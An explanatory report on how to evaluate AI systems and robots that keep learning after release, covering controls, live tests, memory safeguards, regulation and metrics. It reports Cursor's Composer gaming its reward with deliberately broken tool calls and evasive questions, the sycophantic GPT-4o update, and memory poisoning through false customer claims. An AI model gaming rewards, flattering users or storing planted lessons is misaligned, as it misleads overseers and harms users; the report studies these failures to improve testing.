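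At a forum in July 2026, AgiBot executive Yao Maoqing reported an even higher success rate, 99.99% on an electronics production line, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (an article on when robots will have their "ChatGPT moment"). This figure comes from the company alone. Even with no failures, it would take about 30,000 attempts to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A busy production line could supply that many, so the claim is testable.

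### On-site learning, new releases and retraining

People use "robots that learn on the job" for three quite different arrangements, and a result for one says little about the others.

| What happens | Who benefits | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One robot adapts where it works | That site | A frozen copy at the same site |
| A fleet's data help train the next release | Every robot that gets the release | The same release trained without those data |
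| Engineers retrain a model for a new customer | That customer | The model before retraining, with the engineers' time as a cost |

*RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, is an example of on-site adaptation. The large VLA stays frozen and condenses what it perceives into a short summary. A small network uses the summary to adjust the VLA's suggested movements, and learns by trial and error on the robot. Training penalises the small network for straying far from those suggestions, so it refines a roughly correct movement instead of learning one from scratch. Physical Intelligence says this improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data. Since the VLA doesn't change, switching off the small network should restore the old behaviour exactly, which makes a frozen control easy to run.

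*eRLT* (2026), which builds on this idea, does report the frozen VLA's results. Its main measure is the normalised area under the learning curve. The paper compares different ways of summarising what the VLA perceives while keeping the VLA and the learning procedure the same.

The laundry robots of a company called Weave are an example of fleet data improving a release. Physical Intelligence pretrained its π0.6 model with and without Weave's data, then fine-tuned both versions. Including the data reduced interventions per load by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. These are company figures, but the comparison is well designed because the two versions differ only in the data. A third version with the same amount of laundry data from elsewhere would show whether the improvement depended on using data from Weave's own robots.

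Retraining a robot model for a new customer is now a commercial service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a system that lets companies upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on their robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. The robot maker Almond used this process for four days to produce a model that lets its own robot smooth the edges of parts. Because engineers chose the data and decided when to retrain, this is better described as faster engineering than as continual learning.

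New releases also make it harder to judge the value of practice. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its general model performs a wide range of tasks as well as fine-tuned specialists. If so, a customer might get the benefit of months of practice by waiting for an update. Practice would then be worthwhile only to the extent that the new model also improves with it.

### A frozen copy working beside the learner

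Most of these studies compare a model before and after practice. In a real workplace, that comparison can overstate or understate learning, because it attributes every change in performance to it. Over a month, the staff may learn to lay out the shirts more neatly, which would help any robot. The grippers may also wear down, and a new supplier's boxes may be stiffer, which would make the work harder.

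A fair test would therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model working alongside the learning one for the whole period. The frozen copy is the robot equivalent of a stateless run, and the difference between the two scores each week is the gain from learning.

The learner and the system it is compared with should work the same hours on the same kinds of objects, with each batch assigned at random. They should also swap robot bodies regularly, since otherwise the learner might win only because its arm is better calibrated. Any other improvement, such as an update to the camera software, should be given to both.

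The people who judge and rescue the robots shouldn't know which ones are learning. When a person intervenes depends partly on how nervous they are, and someone who expects the learning robot to cope will wait longer. A written rule helps, such as intervening only when an object is about to fall or after 30 seconds without progress. A job that needed a rescue should not count as an autonomous success.

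The test needs more attempts than most laboratory studies use. Each robot has to make about 430 attempts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 90% to 95%. At 15 boxes an hour, that takes about 29 hours, which is practical in a factory. But the same lucky or unlucky circumstances may affect all the attempts made in a week under the same conditions, so the evaluator should also repeat the comparison at several sites.

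To check whether the learner forgets old tasks, the evaluator should choose some jobs before the trial that the learner won't practise, then test both copies on them at the beginning and the end. These tests should include rearranged scenes, where VLAs that seemed to forget nothing on LIBERO often failed. Forgetting is the likely explanation if only the learner gets worse, but if both copies do, the hardware or the room has probably changed. The large fleet studies could have included such a test with little extra work.

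Finally, the test should count minutes of human help, including corrections, labels, resets and engineering. Suppose a frozen robot folds 20 shirts an hour and needs three rescues of two minutes each, or 0.30 minutes of help per shirt. A learning robot folds 26 shirts an hour and needs two such rescues, but someone also spends 15 seconds labelling each shirt, so it needs 0.40 minutes of help per shirt, more than the frozen robot. If it keeps its skill when the labelling stops, it needs 0.15 minutes per shirt, and about 70 more hours of work offset the extra human time from 100 hours of learning. If the shirts change every month and the labelling never stops, the extra time is never offset, although the higher throughput may still justify it.

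The test would be stronger with a third robot that starts from the same model and is trained on new demonstrations, which people spend as many minutes recording as they spend helping the learner. If the learner beats only the frozen copy, the benefit may come from the extra human teaching. Beating the third robot as well would show that the learner gained more from its own experience than people could have taught it in the same time.

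## Measuring and approving learning in a product in use

A frozen copy run alongside the learner is a good control for software agents as well as robots. It is cheaper for software agents, because a company can serve two versions without buying more hardware. The hard part is keeping the versions separate, since notes are easily shared between them and users learn too.

### A learning group and a frozen group

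Suppose a company gives its database agent to 40 teams. It picks 20 at random to get a learning version, which adds to its notes every day. The other 20 get a frozen version with the same weights and the notes from the first day. If the company split individual questions at random instead, an analyst who found out from the learning agent that amounts are in cents might start saying so in every request, and the frozen agent would improve too. For the same reason, teams that share a notes folder should be in the same group.

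Assigning whole teams makes the test less precise than the number of questions suggests, because questions from one team tend to resemble each other. The standard correction is

effective sample = number of questions / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per team and ρ is the correlation between results within a team. With 50 questions per team and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 questions provide about as much information as 340 independent ones. Adding teams therefore helps much more than running the test longer.

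Each log entry needs a date, the version of the weights and notes, and the date when any feedback arrived. AI Engineer's online guide to continual learning points out that the correct answer may arrive long after the question. An evaluator who replays the logs and supplies every answer at once gives the agent information it would not have had.

Dates also matter when a policy changes. If the company starts storing amounts in whole euros on 1 June, the evaluator should score May's answers by the old rule and June's by the new one. An agent that still converts from cents in June has not retained a useful ability. The guide also recommends testing the earlier and updated versions on both a fixed set of old cases and a set of current ones. For example, the success rates might be:

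| Version | Old cases | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 70% | 60% |
| Learning | 68% | 72% |

Learning raises the agent's score on current work by 12 points and lowers it by two on old work. Without the frozen version, the company would see only a rise from 70% to 72% and wrongly conclude that the agent had barely learned, because it would not see that the work had become harder.

Live tests can also leave little usable data. The software company Atlassian tested whether its code reviewer improved when it could see similar past issues. About 3,000 exposures produced 120 suitable runs in the test group, and only 34 of those received the extra context. In those 34, the share of comments that developers acted on rose from 45.9% to 59.3%. If the other 86 runs didn't change and every run counted equally, the improvement across the test group would be less than four percentage points.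 The 34 runs may also have been unusual, since only runs with a similar past issue could receive the extra context.

Finally, the company has to set the gain against what the learning costs:

monthly benefit = gain × jobs per month × value of a success − extra running costs

A gain of 0.05 in accuracy on 10,000 questions means 500 more correct answers. If each saves $4 of an analyst's time, the gain is worth $2,000. Longer inputs might cost an extra $300, and 20 hours of checking notes at $50 an hour would cost $1,000, leaving a net gain of $700. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes a similar decision at Cursor, which tried a more expensive model for compaction in a live test, found a negligible difference in quality and dropped the idea.

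### Learning from banking conversations

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether the feedback a business already collects is enough for an agent with frozen weights to learn. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. Their agent served bank customers simulated by another language model. It could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded if it left the bank's database in the correct state.

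The agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. One version received only a success or failure verdict after each conversation. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, as an employee might after an expert review. The control kept nothing between conversations but could search the same policy documents.

After a conversation ends, the agent rereads it with the feedback and writes a rule that links a situation to an action. If the agent succeeded, it records the decisive action. If it failed and received a correction, it records the correct action, and the software rejects the rule if important details are missing. If it was told only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but must not guess the right answer. In later conversations, the agent searches these rules before it acts.

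| Model and feedback | Average success | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 |

The average includes the first round, when the agent had little or nothing to draw on, so the last round better shows what it had learned. With corrections, Mistral Large's average success improved more in relative terms, but Sonnet had the larger normalised gain, 0.20 compared with 0.11.

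These results show that the agent learned to handle recurring situations, which is useful to a bank that handles the same problems every week, but not that it got better at new problems. By the end of round 1, the agent had rules from nearly all the other tasks, yet it did little better in that round than the control. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate policies.

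They also consider whether the agent simply stored the answers, and reply that each conversation varies, that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies, and that the rules helped a different model. The last point is weak, because an answer key would help a different model too. Still, having the answers was far from enough for Mistral Large. By round 4 it had either solved each of the 97 tasks or received its solution, and it still failed 74 of them.

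For the transfer test, Tablan and colleagues froze the rules from each model's run with corrections and gave them to the other model. Sonnet's rules raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Mistral's rules raised Sonnet's from 24.8% to 31.4%. While building its own rules, Mistral Large averaged 17.0% and solved 23.7% in the last round. The last round is the fairer comparison because the borrowed rules were complete from the start.

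A strict reliability score, the share of tasks solved in all four rounds, would not have shown any of Mistral Large's improvement. That share was 3.1% in each of the model's three conditions, because it excludes any task that the agent fails once and then learns.

The feedback in this experiment was always correct, and each condition ran only once. Real customers may give no verdict or a wrong one, and they rarely repeat a request three times. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies a setting closer to real use, with one live attempt and one piece of feedback per task. Its method saves a copy of the working environment so the agent can practise there later. The agent scores these extra attempts against a rubric based on the live attempt and the feedback on it. This provides more practice from each task, but if the user's feedback was wrong, the practice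 could reinforce the mistake.

### Retraining on what users accept

Cursor puts the lessons into the weights instead. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned these responses into training in 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

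expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that users accept it is above 25%. After each round of training, Cursor released the new version to collect fresh responses from users. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which was possible because the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and see 21 fewer unwanted ones. That makes the product less distracting, but it doesn't show that the model became better at predicting code.

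In a 2026 follow-up, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues applied the same idea to Composer, the coding agent with the five-hour release cycle. They report that in a live comparison between versions, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and the post gives no error margins. But such a comparison is good evidence that an update helped, since both versions face the same mix of users and projects.

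It is unclear whether the loop still runs. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product was now Grok Build. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Présentation de Grok 4.7* describe how the company trained its newer models but don't mention retraining on live responses.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

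Composer learned two ways to get a higher reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

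The second trick would also raise the keep rate, a common measure of success. Heule and Katz track this rate, which is the share of an agent's code that is still in the project after a fixed time. An agent can raise it by attempting only easy edits, just as Tab can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less, so an evaluator should also count how many jobs the agent attempted and finished. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies, since a user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied and one who pastes in an error message probably isn't.

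Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real use than in a simulator, because users who need working code will notice it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but in practice the reward measures only what users do in the next few minutes or hours. A programmer may spend months using code that contains a security hole.

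People may also like an answer that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions had weakened other training signals. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in the live comparison liked it, and OpenAI released it.

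A company can therefore run a well-designed live comparison and still approve a harmful update. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same result. The comparison needs to measure at least one outcome that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval, such as an expert's review of a random sample or whether the code still works a month later.

### Approving an updated version

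Cursor tests each new version of Composer on a fixed suite of tasks before release. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks in Cursor's main suite come from the company's own programming sessions, matched to the code that the programmers eventually kept. The company replaces tasks every few months to keep up with how people use agents. That keeps the test relevant, but detecting forgetting also requires a set of old tasks that never changes. Cursor also runs live tests, which catch output that satisfies an automatic grader but not the programmer.

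Skill tests can't show that an update is safe. AI Engineer's guide cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 further on harmless material and found that both gave more harmful responses afterwards. These are old models, and each went through only one round of further training, so the study doesn't show how much damage builds up over many updates. But it is reason enough to test refusals separately. The test should include both harmful requests that the model should refuse and legitimate ones it should answer, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

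An agent with frozen weights needs the same test with its notes loaded. If customers are happier when the agent skips an identity check, it could store that in its notes as a lesson, and a test of the model without them would not reveal it. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and that OpenAI had no targeted test for the problem. OpenAI has since said that behaviour problems will block a launch.

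When updates are frequent, each one may do too little harm to detect. A company that released a version every five hours would release about 1,750 a year. If each lowered the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, no test of a single update would detect the change, but the total drop would be 17.5 points. The evaluator should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully approved version.

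The company also has to be able to undo an update. OpenAI began to withdraw its GPT-4o update three days after release. With a learning agent, restoring the old weights isn't enough, because notes that the faulty version wrote will still influence the restored one. The company needs saved copies of both θ and s in the update rule, taken at the same moment. Restoring these copies also discards whatever the agent has learned correctly since then. Dated notes help here too, because they let the company remove the entries from the faulty period and keep the rest.

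### Keeping false lessons out of memory

A bank customer could tell the agent that the bank always waives fees for people in their position. If the agent saves this as a rule in memory shared across customers, it may waive fees for everyone. An honest mistake can spread the same way.

Tablan and colleagues include several defences. The agent can't save anything during a conversation, when it may be confidently wrong. It can record a fact only if a tool result supports it, so a customer's word isn't enough. A filter rejects malicious or low-value entries, and later users' feedback affects how highly the system ranks a rule. The tests didn't include wrong feedback or deliberate attacks, so it isn't clear how well these defences work.

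Some of them could also backfire. The agent is not allowed to contradict or weaken a rule that earlier feedback verified, which protects good rules but could preserve an outdated one after a policy change. The system reduces this risk by telling the agent that the policy documents overrule its memory. The system also combines related entries into new ones, so deleting a false entry may leave behind entries derived from it. A store of this kind should record which entries each new one came from.

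Another approach is to test new lessons before using them. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) describes how Cursor's automatic code reviewer turns developers' reactions and replies into candidate rules. Bugbot checks each candidate against new code before letting it influence a review, and disables an active rule that keeps drawing complaints. Developers can also edit or delete rules. By April 2026, more than 110,000 code projects had turned this feature on, but they had only about 44,000 rules in total, so at least 60% of the projects probably had none. Developers were resolving 78% of the problems Bugbot reported, up from 52% in July 2025, but Zhao credits that improvement to ordinary offline development, so the value of the rules is still unknown.

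*A/B Agent* (2026), which proposes changes to recommendation systems, has stricter requirements. Automatic checks and human reviewers screen each proposal before release, and the agent then learns from the results of a live A/B test rather than from its own assessment of the proposal. This is feasible for a company that already tests every change, but it would be far too slow for a note about one customer's preferences.

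An evaluator can measure the defences by planting false lessons in a test copy of the system. The useful measures are the share of planted lessons the system stores, the share of stored lessons it later retrieves, and the share of retrieved lessons that change its actions. The last matters most, because a false lesson does little harm if the agent always checks it against the policy.

### Abilities gained after release

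Epoch AI argues that if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks during use, it is harder for safety tests to establish before release whether it has dangerous capabilities, because it may acquire them afterwards. For example, a model might fail every question about breaking into a certain kind of network, pass its safety review, and then learn how to do it after 50 attempts in a customer's test environment.

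In the banking experiment, Mistral Large improved far more with Sonnet's rules than its own first attempts suggested it would. Those tasks were harmless, but a weaker model could also gain a dangerous ability by using a stronger model's notes. Testing the weaker model alone would not reveal this.

Before release, evaluators can let the model practise a dangerous task, with feedback and saved notes, and measure how quickly it improves. After release, they can periodically copy the deployed system with everything it has stored and run the safety tests again. Neither method covers every case, because the model can't practise every task in advance, and the company may not have access to notes that customers keep on their own computers. But measuring learning speed gives some warning of how soon the original test results will be out of date.

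### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act addresses continual learning in its rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Most coding assistants would fall outside these rules. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the performance of the people a company employs. If it wrongly rejects graduates of one college, it will never get the data showing that they would have done well.

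Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check the system must pass before it goes on the market. But a change to a learning system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the documents for the first assessment. The Act originally applied these obligations from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

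The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, the maker of software that detects pneumonia on X-rays could plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, and specify the test images and minimum accuracy. The maker could then release each retrained version that passed, without a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

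Both sets of rules work best when the provider can say in advance what the system will learn. A provider can realistically do this for a new scanner, but it is much harder for a general agent that writes its own notes. The agent's provider could still set limits, such as which kinds of lessons the agent may store, who can read them, and which test results would stop an update.

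## Turning the measurements into one measure of progress

The tests so far show which systems learned from which kinds of work, but not how fast AI systems in general are getting better at learning. Tracking that would take a chart over several years, like those for general ability. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index can cover several years even as benchmarks change because it uses item response theory, a method from exam design that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

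### What a chart of learning would need

A chart of learning needs two scores for every model, one with experience and one from a stateless run. Without the stateless score, general progress looks like better learning. Suppose last year's best agent scored 0.40 in its stateless run and 0.50 with experience, and this year's scores 0.65 and 0.70. The score with experience has risen by 0.20, but the gain from experience has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and even the normalised gain has fallen from 0.17 to 0.14.

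The test also has to stay the same. EBR-bench is among the closest to a suitable test because it has a control run and human participants, but within months Epoch had reworded its instructions, banned a card and changed its compaction settings. Each change was sensible, but scores from before and after shouldn't be plotted as one trend unless someone reruns a few old models after each change. Companies withdraw old models, so the safest ones to rerun are open-weight models, which anyone can keep.

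If a test never changes, its contents end up in training data. A reasonable compromise is to keep building the test the same way but change the facts in it. A database test could use new column names, units and status codes every year, and old models' stateless scores on each new version would show whether the difficulty had changed.

The chart also needs human scores. They show how much experience a task should take to learn, and whether a flat line means only that nobody could learn the task.

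The chart also needs a unit of experience for its horizontal axis and some protection against gaming. The most ambitious earlier attempt at a common measure used no unit shared by all tasks.

### Five metrics for five kinds of system

In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on lifelong learning. Five teams built systems for five simulated worlds. The systems looked for furniture in houses, identified vehicles from a drone, drove in traffic, explored open terrain and played parts of the game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five metrics that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and its partners used for all the systems.

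| Metric | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later score on a task − score after last training on it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unlearned task after learning another / score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task after learning another / score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score while learning / single-task expert's total | 1 |
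| Sample efficiency | (Peak score / expert's peak) × (expert's experience to peak / system's experience to peak) | 1 |

The single-task expert learns only one of the tasks. Unlike a stateless run, this control shows whether one system that learns every task does as well as a separate system for each. A system can have high sample efficiency and still perform worse than the expert. If a driving system peaks at 0.80 after 100 journeys and the expert peaks at 0.90 after 300, the system's sample efficiency is (0.80 / 0.90) × (300 / 100) = 2.67.

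The unit is the learning experience, the smallest amount of experience from which a system can learn something. It might be 16 images in one task and a whole car journey in another. The size can differ because the suite compares each task's score only with other scores on the same task, so the units cancel out.

The furniture-finding system, led by the University of Pennsylvania, comes closest to a chart of progress, with these averages from three successive evaluations:

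| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −60.1 | −14.0 | 4.4 |
| Forward transfer | 0.89 | 1.95 | 3.11 |
| Backward transfer | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Relative performance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Sample efficiency | 0.66 | 1.88 | 0.83 |

Forgetting fell sharply after the team replaced its learning method, and again after further tuning. Sample efficiency rose and then fell, which Baker and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between learning robustly and learning quickly. They may be right, but the second sample efficiency figure has a standard deviation of 1.96, larger than the figure itself, so the fall is weak evidence of a trade-off.

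The other teams also found that improving one measure often made another worse. On the drone, a component for consolidating memories raised forward transfer from 10.5 to 11.7 but cut performance maintenance from 1.68 to 0.56. When the driving team reduced the protection of old weights to a tenth of its usual strength, relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07 but sample efficiency fell by more than half.

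A system's learning score also depends on the test environment and the task schedule. When the exploration team ran one algorithm on the same tasks in two worlds, its relative performance was 1.2 in the detailed 3D world and 5 in the simpler one. The StarCraft system scored 1.17 when each task came in one long block and 0.91 when tasks alternated.

Of 18 configurations, 13 passed the threshold for forward transfer and only 3 passed the one for performance maintenance. Performance maintenance is hard to pass because a value has to be significantly above the threshold, and a system that kept every old skill exactly would score zero and fail. Across all metrics, the paper's text gives 52 passes out of 90 and a table caption gives 45 out of 85, both slightly more than half.

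Baker and colleagues found only weak correlations between metrics they had expected to rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.33 between performance maintenance and backward transfer, and 0.36 between relative performance and sample efficiency. This makes it harder to build a learning index the way Epoch built its capabilities index, because that method works best when one underlying ability explains most of the scores. But the systems tested were small and specialised, and the metrics might correlate more strongly in large language models, whose general ability affects everything they do.

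A sixth metric, meant to show whether a system recovered faster from each successive drop in performance, failed because some systems never recovered and the results for the rest were too noisy to show a trend. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any measure of change in a rate of change. They also recommend at least 11 runs per test, about twice as many as Continual Learning Bench or EBR-bench typically used. They left out computing cost, which is a serious gap for a company deciding whether learning is worth paying for.

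### Autonomy tiers and a memory score

The *Continual Learning Exam* offers a scale with five tiers, each of which requires the abilities of the tiers below it.

| Tier | What the system does |
|---|---|
| T1 | Follows fixed rules for what to learn, when to update and what to keep |
| T2 | Makes these decisions itself, within one family of tasks |
| T3 | Adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields |
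| T4 | Designs its own investigations of a research problem that people give it |
| T5 | Also chooses which research problems to pursue |

Zhao and colleagues place current agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1, with signs of T2 because they can choose what to note down. The scale describes how much of the learning process people still design, but it doesn't measure how much a system improves. AgiBot's robots learned by fixed rules, which is T1, and still became much more reliable. An agent that chooses its own notes is closer to T2 even if those notes make it worse. The order of the tiers is also debatable, since a system could design and check experiments well, as T4 requires, but remember none of them the next day.

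In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a very different measure, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which classifies human mental abilities using a century of test results. One component of the definition is long-term memory storage. According to the blog post *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* (2025), AI models at the time scored effectively zero on it.

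The post argues that nobody can extrapolate a date for AGI when there is no measurable progress on such a basic ability. But a score of zero can also mean that a test is too coarse to detect small improvements. Agents have since made measurable gains from practice on Epoch's board game. That is a different test, so the gains can't be used to update the 2025 figure.

The memory score also depends on what counts as memory. The post describes retrieved documents and material in the input as workarounds that create an illusion of memory, whereas the broad definition of continual learning counts an agent's notes if they improve its work. The post rightly adds that storing experience isn't the same as learning from it. For example, a database agent could recall every question it had answered and still report cents as dollars.

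A single AGI score can also hide a severe weakness in memory. Hendrycks and others average ten equally weighted abilities, so a system with 80% on nine of them and 0% on memory would score 72%. The post cites a critique by Fourati (2025), who prefers a measure based on a family of averages. One of these, the geometric mean, would give the same system a score of zero.

### A language agent and a robot side by side

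Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a database agent with a robot that assembles boxes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Database agent | Box robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the new experience | 60% | 80% |
| Success with it | 75% | 90% |
| Share of headroom gained | 37.5% | 50% |
| Experience used | 400 questions in 40 hours | 1,200 attempts in 40 hours |
| Score on old tasks, before and after | 80%, 78% | 90%, 81% |
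| Old ability kept | 97.5% | 90% |
| Cost, including human help | $900 | $1,800 |

The share of headroom gained and the share of old ability kept are both ratios, so the evaluator can use them to compare the robot with the agent. The robot removed half of its failures and the agent removed three eighths, but the robot lost a share of its old ability four times as large as the agent did. These comparisons depend on the choice of tasks, since a robot tested on only one easy old task would appear to forget less.

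Costs in dollars are also comparable, at least within one year. Over several years, the price of running a model may fall, which would lower the cost of learning even if the learning had not improved. The evaluator should therefore record hours of human help separately.

Experience is harder to compare. The evaluator can estimate how much experience each system needs to halve its failures. The agent needs about 590 questions, or 59 hours, and the robot needs 1,200 attempts, or 40 hours. The agent therefore learns faster per attempt but slower per hour.

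Neither attempts nor hours are the right unit in general. An attempt might be a box that takes two minutes or a software project that takes two days. The number of hours depends on how many copies run at once. Forty copies of the agent could answer the 400 questions in one hour, although they wouldn't learn from each other until they pooled their notes. Tokens are no better, because much of the input can be repetitive. If the robot's model reads ten images a second at 500 tokens each, it takes in 720 million tokens in 40 hours, while the agent might read 20 million. Most of those images are almost identical to the one before, so the robot hasn't had 36 times as much useful experience.

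Comparing each system with a person gives a more meaningful ratio. If a new analyst halves their errors after 150 questions and a new packer halves theirs after 60 boxes, the agent needs about four times as much experience as a person and the robot needs 20 times as much. The units cancel, as they do in the 2023 suite. The ratio still isn't a pure measure of learning, because the packer already has decades of practice using their hands.

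Combining the columns into one number requires a judgement about what matters. If the evaluator subtracts the share of old ability lost from the share of headroom gained, the robot scores 40 points and the agent 35. If the loss counts double, the agent scores 32.5 and the robot 30. A chart with separate lines for gain, retention, experience and cost would be less misleading than a single line, and would let readers apply their own weights.

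### Raising the score without better learning

A low starting score inflates relative measures, even when nobody intends it. Baker and colleagues first assumed that scores near zero would be rare, then found that they made the transfer ratios explode. A system that goes from 0.01 to 0.10 has a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.60 has a ratio of only 1.2, despite a larger improvement. They added an alternative:

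contrast = (score after − score before) / (score after + score before)

This measure stays between −1 and 1 for non-negative scores, and it works when one score is zero. But it gives the two systems 0.82 and 0.09, so it still strongly favours the one that started weaker.

A developer could exploit this by putting little effort into the stateless run, so an outside evaluator should run that control and use the model's best stateless score from any harness.

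Training on similar material is harder to detect. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of invented card games before testing it on Earthborne Rangers. The training may raise the model's starting score, which would reduce its gain, or it may teach the model which strategies to try, which would make practice more productive and increase the gain. In both cases the final score would rise, although the model might be no better at learning a new database.

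Such training might teach a general skill, such as trying varied strategies before settling on one. Testing the model on a very different kind of work would show whether it did. If the model's gain rises on card games but stays flat on databases and spreadsheets, it has mainly learned about card games. A yearly test should therefore include several families of tasks and keep at least one secret.

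The Continual Learning Exam's dataset is public, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using it to train models to learn better. That could produce more useful agents, but the exam's 120 ladders would no longer be new to an agent trained on them.

### Training loss as a rival yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that avoids many of these difficulties. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models, and inform shared safety standards, by how well they predict text:

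loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

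Loss is useful for charting progress because the same text can be used for years, the result doesn't depend on a harness, and measuring it requires no human judges. But developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning and release, so it doesn't reflect what a system learns later. A database agent with frozen weights, for example, has the same loss on Friday as on Monday, even if it learned a lot that week.

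An evaluator could adapt the idea by measuring how much an agent's notes reduce its loss on the following week's queries. This would take little compute and need no answer key. But a lower loss may not mean better answers. In the medical training experiment, the model became better at predicting medical text while its answers got worse.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. 机器之心's article on Anthropic's published loss figures, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

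Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning. The article gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, and attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If loss can fail to reflect most of what happened in training during those years, it is even less suited to tracking what happens after release.

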